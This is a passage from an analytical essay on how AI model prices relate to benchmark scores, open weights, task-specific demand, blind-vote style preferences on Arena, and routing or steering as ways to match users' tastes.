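These figures are based on list prices and don't isolate what buyers would pay. Stronger models usually need more computing, so part of the 3.9 percent reflects higher costs rather than willingness to pay for quality. The comparison also weights rarely used and popular models equally, which may lower the share of variation that scores explain. It also leaves out output tokens. For the typical model, these cost three times as much as input tokens, and the ratio is higher for stronger models, so input prices understate what a high score costs.

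Among models more than a year old, each extra benchmark point went with a price about 14 percent higher. This is probably because closed models mostly keep their launch prices, so a strong old model is still priced as it was when few others were as good.

Price correlates more closely with a narrower measure of quality, how much a model knows. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tests 20 models' knowledge of a range of subjects and compares the results with their output prices on OpenRouter in September and October 2026. The scores have a correlation of 0.69 with the logarithm of price, so they account for nearly half of the variation in log price in this small sample. Even so, DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, scored 0.340 at 42 cents per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.213 at $5.

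### The open-weight discount

Whether a model's weights are open is the best predictor of its price in these comparisons. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87 percent less than closed models with the same score, and give the discount as about 90 percent in their summary. If a closed model costs $5 per million tokens, an open-weight model with the same score would cost about 65 cents. In the comparison that also accounts for age and provider, being closed raises a model's price by the same amount as scoring 38 points higher on the index. For scale, the median token on OpenRouter at the time came from a model that scored 44.

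Some models still get the same score. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small open-weight model from China, scored 52 on the index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Most buyers chose closed models in 2025, though nearly all would have chosen open-weight ones if benchmark scores covered everything they needed to know. The open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December, when closed models such as xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 had become popular. That month, Aubakirova and colleagues called a share of roughly 30 percent an "equilibrium".

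According to OpenRouter, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31 percent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 percent in the week of November 23, 2026. Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending. Together, the two shares imply that the average token costs roughly ten times as much on a closed model as on an open-weight one, though the models differ in quality and customers use them for different work.

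Usage of closed models grew even as their share fell. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and about 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Between those weeks, weekly usage of closed models rose fifteenfold, from about 3.7 trillion tokens to about 55 trillion, while usage of open-weight models rose from under 2 trillion to nearly 200 trillion. Most of the shift in shares came from new work that went to cheap models. Agents account for much of it because they send the same instructions and files back to the model at every step. The average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a human user. Token counts therefore reflect how much text models process more than which models buyers value, so share of spending is a better guide to pricing power.

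Nagle and Yue estimated how much buyers could have saved in 2025 by switching from closed models to open-weight ones. They call a closed model dominated if some open-weight model scored higher and cost less, and they calculated the savings if all usage of dominated models had moved to the better open-weight ones. On OpenRouter, the savings came to between $104 million and $146 million, or 57 to 80 percent of what customers spent there. Applying the middle of that range to an outside estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market gives savings of $24.8 billion. Other estimates of the market and of the savings rate give between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

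The $24.8 billion total depends heavily on scaling up from less than 1 percent of the market, and it assumes that prices would stay the same if most buyers moved. A provider losing customers would probably cut its prices before most of them left. The calculation also counts only price and benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and treat the total as the value that buyers implicitly place on everything else. That is a fair reading if buyers knew about the cheaper models, but if many did not, part of the total reflects their lack of information.

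### Why buyers pay more for the same score

Buyers probably paid part of the premium for quality that the 2025 index did not measure. None of its eight tests required a model to carry out a long series of steps with tools, as agents do. OpenRouter reports that only a few companies had models that could do this well in January and February 2026, and that use of open-weight models surged once those models became good enough. The timing supports this explanation, though falling prices and the growth of agents over the same months would also have helped the cheaper models.

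Service is another kind of quality that the index leaves out. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found, in data from late 2025, that hosts of the same open-weight model differ in how quickly they answer, how much text they accept and how they report errors. Demirer and colleagues found that in 14 percent of cases, a host took more than five times as long to start answering as the fastest host of the same model. Buyers of open-weight models have to find a good host or run the model themselves, while buyers of closed models usually deal with the maker. This can explain some premium for closed models. But OpenRouter can choose among hosts automatically, and better service alone seems unlikely to be worth seven times the price.

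Trust could matter too. Demirer and colleagues mention brand reputation, privacy and customer support, and Nagle and Yue add reluctance to use foreign models. Concern about where data goes can explain only part of that reluctance, because a company can run a Chinese open-weight model on an American host or on its own machines. OpenRouter's customers still use Chinese models heavily. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week to November 22, 2026, the six Chinese models among the nine most used there processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens. But small developers may worry less than banks or hospitals, and OpenRouter's data can't show what banks and hospitals do.

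Habit is the weakest explanation for this group. OpenRouter's single interface makes it easy to change models, and developers did so often. None of the ten most used models of December 2025 had existed in February. Customers kept moving from one closed model to another, while most tokens still went to closed models. If habit played a part, it attached customers to a company or to the idea of a premium model rather than to the model they already had.

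*Tokens Aren't Fungible*, an essay by whoisnnamdi, groups all of this under "latent demand". The term comes from research on the stock market, where the economists Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo use it for investors' demand for features of a stock that researchers can't observe. They found that latent demand explains most of the differences in stock returns, and the essay argues that the same is true for AI models. It also argues that the maker's identity is the biggest single influence on price.

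The regressions don't establish that. Adding the provider to a regression that already controls for open weights raises the explained variation by 13 percentage points, but open weights account for much of the difference between providers. No regression uses the provider alone. With 152 models and dozens of companies, giving each company its own baseline would also improve the fit somewhat even if the company's name made no difference.

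The larger difficulty is that latent demand is whatever demand remains unexplained. It could consist of taste, unmeasured quality, distrust or mistakes, which affect prices differently. A rival can remove a premium for unmeasured quality by building a better model, and experience can remove one based on ignorance, but a premium based on taste would survive both. The jump in open-weight usage during 2026 shows that what looked like a stable preference in 2025 depended at least partly on the models available then.

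### Different tasks, different leaders

The measured quality that buyers use also varies by task. In the 30 days to December 6, 2025, the average model score, weighted by tokens, was 0.51 (51 points) in programming and 0.47 in science, but 0.37 in trivia and 0.32 in translation. The best available model scored above 0.7. Even the 90th-percentile token came from a model that scored only about 0.6, so few customers in any field were buying the highest-scoring models.

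Prices varied much more than scores. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank highly in search results), 17 cents for translation, and 16 cents for legal work, where mistakes can be expensive. Programming had the highest average score, 19 points above translation, which had the lowest. At 3.9 percent a point, that gap would roughly double the price, but the highest price was nearly nine times the lowest. Buyers in different fields therefore chose models that differ in ways the index doesn't measure, or hadn't moved to better-value ones.

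No single model led in every category, but Google's models led in just over half of them. Anthropic's models led in programming, each new Claude replacing the last, until Grok Code Fast 1 overtook them. Programming and legal customers moved to new models quickly, while trivia and marketing customers still used an older version of the Google model they preferred. Companies using Azure also favored different models depending on their industry, though nearly all of those models were OpenAI's.

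Within a category, usage was highly concentrated. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), is the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal sellers score 2,500. Translation scored close to 8,000, about what two sellers with shares of 89 and 11 percent would score. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, the equivalent of two or three equal sellers. The figure for all categories together was much lower because the leaders differ from one category to the next.

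Demirer and colleagues found about the same HHI whether they counted models or the companies that make them. This suggests that each leading company owed its share in a category mainly to one model. If one company's two models each had 25 percent of a category, the company would have 50 percent, and concentration would be clearly higher by company than by model. The similar figures are therefore evidence against the paper's inference that when customers in a category use several models, these often come from the same company.

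Concentration brought no obvious pricing power. Translation was the most concentrated category and one of the cheapest. A model can win nearly all of the translation work because it is cheap and good enough, then lose it if its price rises. A single large customer may also determine which model leads a small category. Programming, roleplay and technology account for about four-fifths of all tokens, so translation and the other categories are each small.

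### Taste or fit to tasks

Different categories have different leaders, which Demirer and colleagues describe as horizontal differentiation. But the same pattern could arise without any difference in taste, because some models fit certain tasks better. It could also come from purely vertical differentiation, if programmers will pay for a better model and translators are happy with a cheap one.

High concentration within categories is evidence against strong differences in taste, at least in some fields. If people with the same job wanted noticeably different models, they would split the category among several. In the two-seller version of Hotelling's model, a leader reaches 89 percent of buyers only when its quality lead is worth about 2.3 times *t*, the strength of taste. The follower's markup is then less than a quarter of *t*. If translation works this way, it leaves little room for a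 provider that relies on being different.

Two or three companies shared the programming work, perhaps partly because programmers disagree about which model is best. However, "programming" covers many jobs, from fixing one line to designing a web page, so programmers may simply be using different models for different tasks. The data also don't show individual users' tastes, because OpenRouter's customers are largely apps, and one developer may pick a model for 10,000 users. Votes on the website Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, reflect individual taste more closely.

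### One price list for every task

A provider that leads in one field can't raise its price for that field alone, because its price list sets the same rate per token for every use of a model. Suppose that serving costs $2 per million tokens and rivals sell at cost. Programmers would pay up to $6 more for the provider's model than for a rival's, and translators up to 50 cents more. With equal numbers of each, the provider earns the most by charging $8, which brings in $6 per million tokens from programmers but loses the translators. Charging $2.50 would keep both groups but earn only 50 cents per million tokens. A leader in programming would therefore leave translation to cheaper models, which is roughly the pattern on OpenRouter in 2025.

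The provider can recover some of the lost business by offering a second, cheaper model. This is easier when the two models suit different tasks than when one is simply better. If the cheap model translates well but writes poor code, programmers won't switch to it, so its low price puts no pressure on the price of the expensive one. Pricing input and output separately also lets the provider charge some customers more than others. Providers charge relatively more for output on stronger models, so a customer who uses the model mostly to write pays more per token overall than one who mostly sends it documents to read, even on the same price list.

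Either method works only as long as rivals can't match the model at the valuable task. In 2025 providers did not adjust their prices as they gained and lost leads in particular fields. Prices changed in only 1.8 percent of weeks for closed models, compared with 5.5 percent for open-weight models, and Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

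## What people prefer when they compare answers without knowing the model

The customers in usage records know each model's name and price, and many have built software around the model they use, so their choices don't show how much of a model's appeal comes from its answers. In blind comparisons, people judge only the answers. They largely agree that more capable models are better, but they disagree widely about how an answer should look.

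### Two answers and one vote

Most of the evidence comes from Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and then sees the models' names. Visitors had cast more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025, according to *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025).

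Arena picks the two models at random, which makes the votes useful for studying taste. When customers choose their own models, those who like long answers tend to pick models that write them, so it is hard to separate a model's merits from its users' tastes. On Arena, a visitor who likes long answers sees the same mix of models as everyone else. Both models also answer the same prompt, so neither gets an easier task.

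But visitors choose whether to vote. Fradkin and colleagues point out that people may vote more often when an answer suits their taste, and random pairing does not correct this. Visitors also pay nothing extra for a more expensive model, and because voting is unpaid, they gain little by spending ten minutes checking whether an answer is true.

### A model of one vote

Fradkin and colleagues study 128,317 votes on English-language prompts, which people cast in mid-2024 and mid-2025 on answers from 105 models. In their choice model, each answer has a value to the voter, measured in logits, and the voter picks the answer with the higher value or rejects both. The value has four parts:

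value = style + model − errors + chance

To measure errors, the researchers had another AI model, GLM 5.2, rate the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, ignoring style, length and helpfulness. An answer gets a 10 if every checkable claim is correct, and a 7 if it contains a minor error or an unsupported claim. The researchers estimated the penalty for each rating from the votes, assuming only that a less accurate answer never has a smaller penalty. For the average voter, the penalty is 0.29 logits for a 7, 1.3 for a 3 and 5.2 for a 0.

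Style covers thirteen features, including length, bold text, tables, emoji, links and how confident the answer sounds. The researchers reduce each prompt to three numbers that help predict which features its winning answer will have, then use those numbers to calculate how the prompt shifts the weight on each feature. The penalty for errors also depends on these numbers. Voters care less about accuracy on prompts that call for long, heavily formatted answers.

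The model part is a constant for each AI model. It captures any lasting appeal that accuracy and style don't explain. Voters can also differ in how much they like reasoning models, models that accept long texts and models with high benchmark scores. Everything else about the choice counts as chance.

### What the average voter rewards

An answer rated 10 beats an otherwise identical answer rated 7 only 57 percent of the time. Serious errors matter more. An answer rated 7 beats one rated 3 in 73 percent of comparisons, and an answer rated 0 almost never wins. Extra length helps an answer more than correcting small mistakes does, since an answer one standard deviation longer wins 60 percent of the time.

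Voters probably care about accuracy more than these figures suggest. A vote reflects only the errors that the voter notices, and few people will spot one wrong date in a long history lesson. The ratings are also imperfect. When Claude Opus 4.8 rated a sample of the same answers, it agreed with the first AI judge on whether accuracy was low, middling or high for 81 percent of them. Random mistakes in the ratings weaken the measured link between accuracy and votes.

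Higher benchmark scores raise a model's win rate only modestly. When two answers are equally accurate and have the same style, a model that scores ten points higher on the 2025 version of the Intelligence Index has an advantage of 0.12 logits, enough to win 53 percent of comparisons. More capable models also tend to write more accurate and better-formatted answers, and including that benefit raises the advantage to 0.25 logits, or 56 percent. Caoui, who doesn't rate the accuracy of individual answers, estimates 0.34 logits, or 58 percent.

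Four-fifths of the models in the sample score between 25 and 63. At 0.25 logits per ten points, a model at the bottom of that range would still win about 28 percent of the votes against one at the top.

This is partly because the quality of a model's answers varies a great deal. Differences between models account for only 9 percent of the variation in accuracy ratings, and the rest is among answers from the same model. When Fradkin and colleagues had nine models each answer the same prompts five times, the value of one model's answers to a single prompt had a standard deviation of 0.56 logits, more than twice the advantage associated with ten benchmark points.

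### Where voters disagree

For the average voter, adding a table to an answer is worth 0.16 logits, so the answer with the table wins 54 percent of the time. But the weight on tables varies across voters with a standard deviation of 0.78. The choice model assumes that these weights follow a bell curve, which implies that 42 percent of voters prefer the answer without the table.

Individual preferences can be much stronger than the average suggests. A person one standard deviation above the average gives a table a weight of 0.94 and chooses it 72 percent of the time, while a person one standard deviation below gives it −0.62 and chooses it 35 percent of the time. Caoui's estimates, an average of 0.21 and a spread of 0.85, imply that 40 percent of people dislike tables.

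| Feature added to one of two identical answers | Average weight (logits) | Spread across people | Win rate with the average voter | People who prefer the answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 49% | 52% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 52% | 46% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 54% | 42% |
| More length (one standard deviation) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 60% | 9% |

Length is close to a vertical difference, because nearly everyone would choose the longer of two otherwise identical answers. Links, emoji and tables are horizontal differences, because the average voter barely cares about them but many individuals strongly like or dislike them.

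The researchers can estimate this spread without following the same people over time, because disagreement about style weakens the effect of everything else. When two answers have the same style, one rated 7 beats one rated 3 in 73 percent of comparisons. If only one of them contains a link, the link can outweigh the errors for voters who love or hate links. With a spread of 1.5, the more accurate answer then wins only about 67 percent of the time, whereas it would still win 73 percent if everyone were indifferent to links. The researchers can infer how much people disagree from the size of such drops across many thousands of votes.

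Voters hardly differ in how much they value benchmark scores. The estimated spread is 0.02 logits per ten points, too small to distinguish from zero. Caoui likewise finds that the value of a model's abilities varies more between prompts than between people, while the value of formatting, readability and tone varies more between people. Ability therefore mostly affects a model's quality and its fit to a task, while judgments of style depend mostly on personal taste.

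Taste can draw customers to a provider only if its models have a distinctive style, as several providers' models did in 2025. Caoui found tables in about 30 to 40 percent of answers from OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and in 24 percent of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Anthropic's models rarely used them. Google and xAI's models wrote the longest answers, and Anthropic's wrote short ones. Over time, OpenAI's models became easier to read, while Anthropic's adopted more complex vocabulary. Fradkin and colleagues calculate that 53 percent of users would be better served by a model other than the one that suits the average user best.

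Still, these differences explain little about any single vote. On 12,921 votes the researchers set aside for testing, their full model gave the actual outcome a typical probability of about 40 percent. A simpler version, in which everyone has the same tastes on every prompt, gave it about 39 percent. Guessing among the three options would give 33 percent.

### How much of the progress was style

Caoui uses votes from the same two periods to study why users were better off in July 2025 than a year earlier, measured by consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Caoui infers people's tastes from the votes and applies them to the models available at each date. The calculation uses a mix of prompts based on OpenAI's data on what people ask ChatGPT, because Arena's visitors ask far more mathematics and coding questions than most people do.

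If people pick the best model for each prompt, surplus rises from 4.60 logits to 6.35 in 2025. Caoui recalculates the 2025 figure as if every model had the average style of 2024 (length, formatting and tone), and surplus still reaches 5.66. Better models therefore account for 1.06 of the 1.75 logits gained, or 61 percent, and changes in style account for the rest.

| Type of prompt | Share of the gain from better models, if people choose a model for each prompt | Share if people stay with one provider |
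|---|---|---|
| Coding | 71% | 68% |
| Mathematics | 68% | 66% |
| Writing | 65% | 62% |
| Finding information | 60% | 57% |
| Casual conversation | 57% | 54% |
| Practical guidance | 56% | 53% |
| All | 61% | 58% |

Style accounts for 44 to 47 percent of the gain in practical guidance, which includes how-to questions and personal advice. Someone who wants a working program cares mostly about whether the model can write it, while someone planning a trip also benefits from a clear list.

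The 61 percent overstates the contribution of intelligence in one respect, because it also counts the growth of the menu from 11 models in 2024 to 22 in 2025. A logit model includes a random liking for every option, so doubling the menu adds about 0.69 logits even if the new models are no better than the old ones. That is nearly two-thirds of the 1.06 logits that the calculation attributes to better models.

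Caoui's choice to count length as style works in the opposite direction, because longer answers can also be more complete, and the average answer grew from 563 tokens in 2024 to 995 in 2025. The comparison between types of prompt is more reliable than the overall share, because the menu doubled for every type.

Caoui converts the gain to dollars using a survey estimate that the average American user got $98 of value a month from language models in 2024. The gain is $37 a month if people choose a model for each prompt and $53 if they stay with one provider. Most of the gap comes from the method. The two gains are nearly the same in logits, at 1.75 and 1.83, but Caoui converts each to a percentage of a different starting level and applies both percentages to the same $98.

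### When a higher score is a drawback

Caoui also splits the benchmark score into a knowledge score, based on tests of academic and scientific questions, and a coding score. On every prompt in the data, voters prefer models with higher knowledge scores. Among models with the same knowledge score, a higher coding score raises the value of an answer on coding and mathematics prompts but lowers it on at least half of the prompts for writing, casual conversation and finding information.

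A higher score on the same benchmark can therefore indicate better quality in one task and worse quality in another. At equal prices, a programmer would choose the model with the higher coding score, and a novelist might choose the one with the lower score. Caoui suggests that improving a model's coding may make it less fluent. The votes can't confirm this, because providers that train a model heavily on code may also put less effort into its conversational ability. In either case, a provider that leads in coding won't necessarily attract writers too.

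Reasoning models also do worse in these votes than their benchmark scores would predict. Caoui attributes this to their slower answers, but the Arena data don't record speed. On a similar platform that records it, voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to load.

### Controlling for style

On SEAL Showdown, the AI data company Scale AI asks people who are already chatting with a model to compare its next answer with one from a rival model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other wins 67 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter wins 20 percent. The voters are different people from Arena's, so this is separate evidence that voters reward length.

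Whether a preference for longer answers is a bias depends on the purpose of the ranking. Arena and Scale AI both turn votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single strength and uses the difference between two strengths to predict how likely one is to beat the other. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64 percent. The basic version gives an AI model that wins by writing more the same credit as one that wins by being right.

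LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, introduced a second ranking that controls for length, headers, bold text and lists. A style control adds a term to the prediction:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + weight × (style of A − style of B)

Suppose model A writes longer answers than model B and beats it 60 percent of the time. If the extra length alone would give one of two equally strong models a 60 percent win rate, a ranking that controls for length rates A and B as equal.

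With controls for answer length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth on Scale AI's platform, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to eighth. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from fifth to third.

The controlled ranking is more useful to a company that wants a model to extract dates from contracts, but less useful for predicting which chatbot people will like, because it removes something that affects their choices. Neither ranking can show differences in taste, since each gives every model a single score. For example, a model that uses many tables gets a small bonus from the average voter, even though 42 percent of people prefer answers without them.

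### The dispute over Arena's rankings

Providers advertise their Arena scores, so they have a reason to build models whose answers win votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a special version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Among the Meta models Caoui compared, the special version wrote the longest answers, used tables most and had the most upbeat tone.

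Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices favored a few large providers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, while Arena published scores only for models that providers later released. A provider that tests many versions and releases the top scorer gets an inflated score, because that version probably benefited from luck as well as quality. In a simulation, the researchers estimated that testing 10 to 20 versions raises the score by roughly 50 to 100 points.

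The researchers also tried it on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Both models came from Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and employs many of the researchers.

A second complaint was that large providers learn more from Arena because they receive more of its data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30 percent. When the researchers raised Arena's share of a model's training data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its results on other tasks improved little.

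Arena replied that any provider could test private versions and that it had published its policy in March 2024. It said the two identical copies had scored within each other's margins of error and the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the real gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It also objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters.

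Arena's objections to the simulation and the identical copies are fair. The margins of error of the two different versions also overlap slightly, and choosing the better of two versions partly means finding a better model. But the disputed score differences reflect only small differences in preference. The 38-point lead that put one version nine places above the other means winning 55 percent of comparisons, and an 11-point lead means winning 52 percent. A model can rise several places on the leaderboard with an advantage that most users would hardly notice.

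Arena has since adopted some of the proposed changes. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score from private testing stays preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release, and Arena publicly lists the models it has retired. Providers can still test several private versions and withdraw them, which Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to forbid. Arena also reports the range of ranks each model could hold, given the uncertainty in the scores.

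The dispute matters less for the two preference studies, because they analyze individual votes rather than rankings. If a provider designs its answers to please Arena's voters, the voters see different answers, but their votes still show which features they like.

### From votes to pricing power

The two studies use the same public releases of Arena data, so they don't independently confirm each other. Arena's visitors also include many researchers, engineers and early adopters, who may notice differences that most people would miss. Caoui adjusts for the unusual mix of prompts but can't adjust for how Arena's visitors differ from the general public.

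A more serious gap for pricing is that the studies don't separate lasting tastes from passing moods. The votes would look the same whether 42 percent of people always dislike tables or everyone dislikes them 42 percent of the time, but only in the first case would a provider that avoids tables give some customers a lasting reason to stay. Fradkin and colleagues treat every vote as if it came from a different person, and in the 2025 data Caoui can identify people only within a single session. On average, the data contain about one and a half comparisons per person or session.

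Two observations suggest that some tastes last. After OpenAI released GPT-5, it brought back the older GPT-4o because users still preferred its style, although GPT-5 was more capable. In a 2026 experiment described in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena turned a tenth of its ordinary chats with a single model into blind comparisons partway through. Voters favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena treats this as a bias and corrects for it, but it could also reflect taste, since people in ordinary chats pick their own model. However, GPT-4o's users may just have been attached to what they knew, and Arena's voters may have favored a familiar style because it fit better with the earlier text.

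The votes also come mostly from short exchanges, averaging 1.3 prompts per conversation. Agents now account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter, and few people read the text an agent produces along the way, so emoji and tables should matter much less in that work and finishing the task correctly should matter more. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents partly by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. That is better evidence of whether the work was useful, but the ranking still averages across all users.

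Finally, nobody on Arena pays, so the studies measure preferences in logits, not dollars. Caoui considers this a minor problem for consumers, since only about 5 percent of ChatGPT users had a paid subscription. It is a large problem for estimating a provider's markup, because the votes can't be used to measure how much a higher price lowers an answer's value. A spread of 0.78 logits in the taste for tables is worth $1.56 per million tokens if each extra dollar per million tokens lowers that value by half a logit, but only 16 cents if it lowers it by five logits.

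## Which advantages a rival or a router can reproduce

Differing tastes support a markup only while buyers can't get the same fit elsewhere. A router might provide that fit by sending each request to the model that suits the person asking, and steering might provide it by adding a few instructions that change one model's style. Fradkin and colleagues simulated both, using tastes they estimated from Arena votes.

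### Ten models against one

The researchers collected answers from ten models to 4,916 Arena prompts and simulated 1,000 users, drawing each user's tastes at random from their estimates. They compared every policy with always serving Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model the average user would like best. A policy's win rate is the chance that a user would prefer its answer to Gemini's, so a policy no better than always serving Gemini scores 50 percent.

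The simplest router looks at all ten answers and picks the one the average user would like best for that prompt. It wins 54 percent of the time, partly because it picks Gemini's answer on 61 percent of prompts. A personalized router, which also uses the individual's tastes, wins 65 percent of the time. The average gain rises from 0.25 to 0.81 logits, so about two-thirds of the personalized router's gain comes from information about the person.

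| Policy | Answers generated per request | Average gain (logits) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from ten models' answers, using the prompt | 10 | 0.25 | 54% |
| Pick from ten models' answers, using the prompt and the person's tastes | 10 | 0.81 | 65% |
| Pick from ten Gemini answers, using the prompt | 10 | 0.32 | 56% |
| Pick from ten Gemini answers, using the prompt and the person's tastes | 10 | 0.55 | 61% |
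| Choose a model before it answers, using the prompt | 1 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Choose a model before it answers, using 40 past choices | 1 | 0.14 | 53% |
| Choose a model before it answers, using the prompt and 40 past choices | 1 | 0.20 | 54% |
| Steer Gemini to the person's tastes | 1 | 1.0 | 68% |
| Choose a model by the person's tastes, then steer it | 1 | 1.3 | 72% |

The steering results come from a smaller test with 100 users and 100 prompts, in which the personalized router also won 65 percent.

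Having ten answers to choose from helps even if one model wrote them all, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. To separate this effect from the value of using different models, Gemini was run nine more times on each prompt. When the router has information about the person's tastes, picking from ten Gemini answers gains 0.55 logits, two-thirds of the gain from picking from ten different models' answers. Without that information, ten Gemini answers do slightly better than answers from ten models. Using different models therefore helps only a router that has information about the person, and adds just 0.27 logits.

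Writing ten answers to deliver one is also expensive, and the study leaves out cost and delay. A router that chose a model before any answer was written would be cheaper. Using only the prompt, it does no better than always serving Gemini. Using 40 of the person's past choices, it wins 53 percent of the time, and using both, it wins 54 percent. Even a perfect forecast of each model's typical answer would miss the variation from one answer to the next, which is about as large as a model's typical advantage or disadvantage on a particular prompt. But the study's forecasts were also weak, so a better router could probably win somewhat more than 54 percent of the time.

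### What a short instruction can copy

To test steering, Fradkin and colleagues turned each imaginary user's strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as keeping answers short or leaving out emoji. Gemini's steered answers won 68 percent of the time, slightly more often than the personalized router's did with ten models. The instructions helped only the user they described, and the steered answers won 49 percent of the time when judged by the average user's tastes.

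Links account for 42 percent of the gain. The choice model scores an answer higher for containing a link whether or not the link works, and steering may have added some broken links. If people cared half as much about links as estimated, steering and personalized routing would each win 65 percent. If they didn't care about links at all, steering would win 61 percent and routing 64 percent.

The test also favors steering in a way that is harder to measure, because the same estimates of taste supplied the instructions and graded the results, and no person voted on a steered answer. Caoui is more skeptical of instructions, arguing that they can change how much a model writes or what persona it adopts but that providers largely fix tone and style in training. Caoui's view and the test's result could both be right, since almost all of steering's measured gain came from links, emoji, tables and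 length, which are easy to request in a sentence. A sense of humor or a way of handling disagreement may be harder to request, and the simulation does not measure either.

Even so, the results weaken the case that style protects prices. In Hotelling's model, a seller has pricing power because some buyers live closer to it than to its rival. Steering lets a seller move to each buyer's location at almost no cost, which shrinks the distance that supported the markup. A customer who likes short answers without tables doesn't have to pay extra for a model that writes that way by default.

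Steering doesn't remove all differences in taste. Choosing a model to suit the person and then steering it gains 1.3 logits, compared with 1.0 for steering Gemini alone. Some of the remaining difference reflects tastes for features that an instruction can't add, such as step-by-step reasoning or the ability to accept very long texts. These tastes affect which single model suits someone best more than tastes for style do. If people differed only in their tastes for the models' other features, 47 percent would be better off with a model other than the average user's favorite, compared with 27 percent if they differed only in their tastes for style. A rival can copy those features, but only by building a model that has them.

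Steering also leaves differences in quality intact. It made each of the six models tested worth about one logit more to the intended user, and GPT-4o's answers were worth about 0.8 logits less than Gemini's both before and after steering. Steering therefore hurts a provider that relies on a distinctive style to make up for a weaker model, but a provider with a better model keeps its lead.

### How quickly a rival can learn someone's tastes

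A provider that has served someone for a year has had time to learn their tastes, which could keep them from leaving for an equally good rival. Fradkin and colleagues simulated how fast a new platform could catch up. In each round, the user saw two answers and chose one or rejected both, and the platform updated its estimate of the user's tastes. The platform had closed 29 percent of the gap between the router that uses only the prompt and the personalized router after 10 rounds, and 58 percent after 40. Instructions based on those 40 choices gave Gemini 63 percent of the gain it would get from perfect knowledge of the user's tastes.

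Someone who uses a chatbot every day would soon make forty choices, so the lock-in from learned tastes looks modest. The new platform did start with an estimate of how tastes vary across the population, but that estimate came from public data, and a newcomer could do the same. A customer can speed up the learning by telling the new model what they like.

Learning would probably take longer in practice, because people don't usually compare two answers each time they chat, so a provider has to infer their tastes from weaker signals. The simulation also assumes that a person's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. If those tastes partly reflect passing moods, a rival has less to learn, but the first provider's knowledge is also worth less.

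### Who gains from routing

If every imaginary user had to choose one model for everything, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be the best choice for 47 percent of them, and only five of the ten models would be best for more than 2 percent. Under the personalized router, Gemini's share of requests falls to 29 percent, and MiniMax M1, an open-weight model from China that was not among those five, gets 10 percent. The models the router chooses average 63 points on the Intelligence Index, against 70 for Gemini. Routing therefore brings work to niche providers that would rarely win all of a customer's business. They get some of this work by luck, since a weaker model will sometimes write the best of ten answers.

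A provider whose model gets more work cannot necessarily charge a higher price. When a buyer can combine models, each seller can charge only for what its model adds to the rest, and one model among ten usually adds little. A router that considers price can also move requests away from a provider as soon as that provider charges more, without any action by the customer.

Fradkin and colleagues warn that power could shift to the router, because its fees, default rankings and objectives affect where requests go. How much a router could charge depends on how much better its choices are than the customer's own. A router that chooses before seeing any answers won only 54 percent of the time, so it could charge little. A provider with its own record of a customer's tastes may be better placed, since it can steer its best model to suit them and generate just one answer per request.

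### The GPT-4o episode

The simulations assume that people don't mind being moved from one model to another, but many ChatGPT users objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, calling the new models "cold" and "robotic", and that OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

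*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the nine days around the change. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how strongly some people felt but not how many did.

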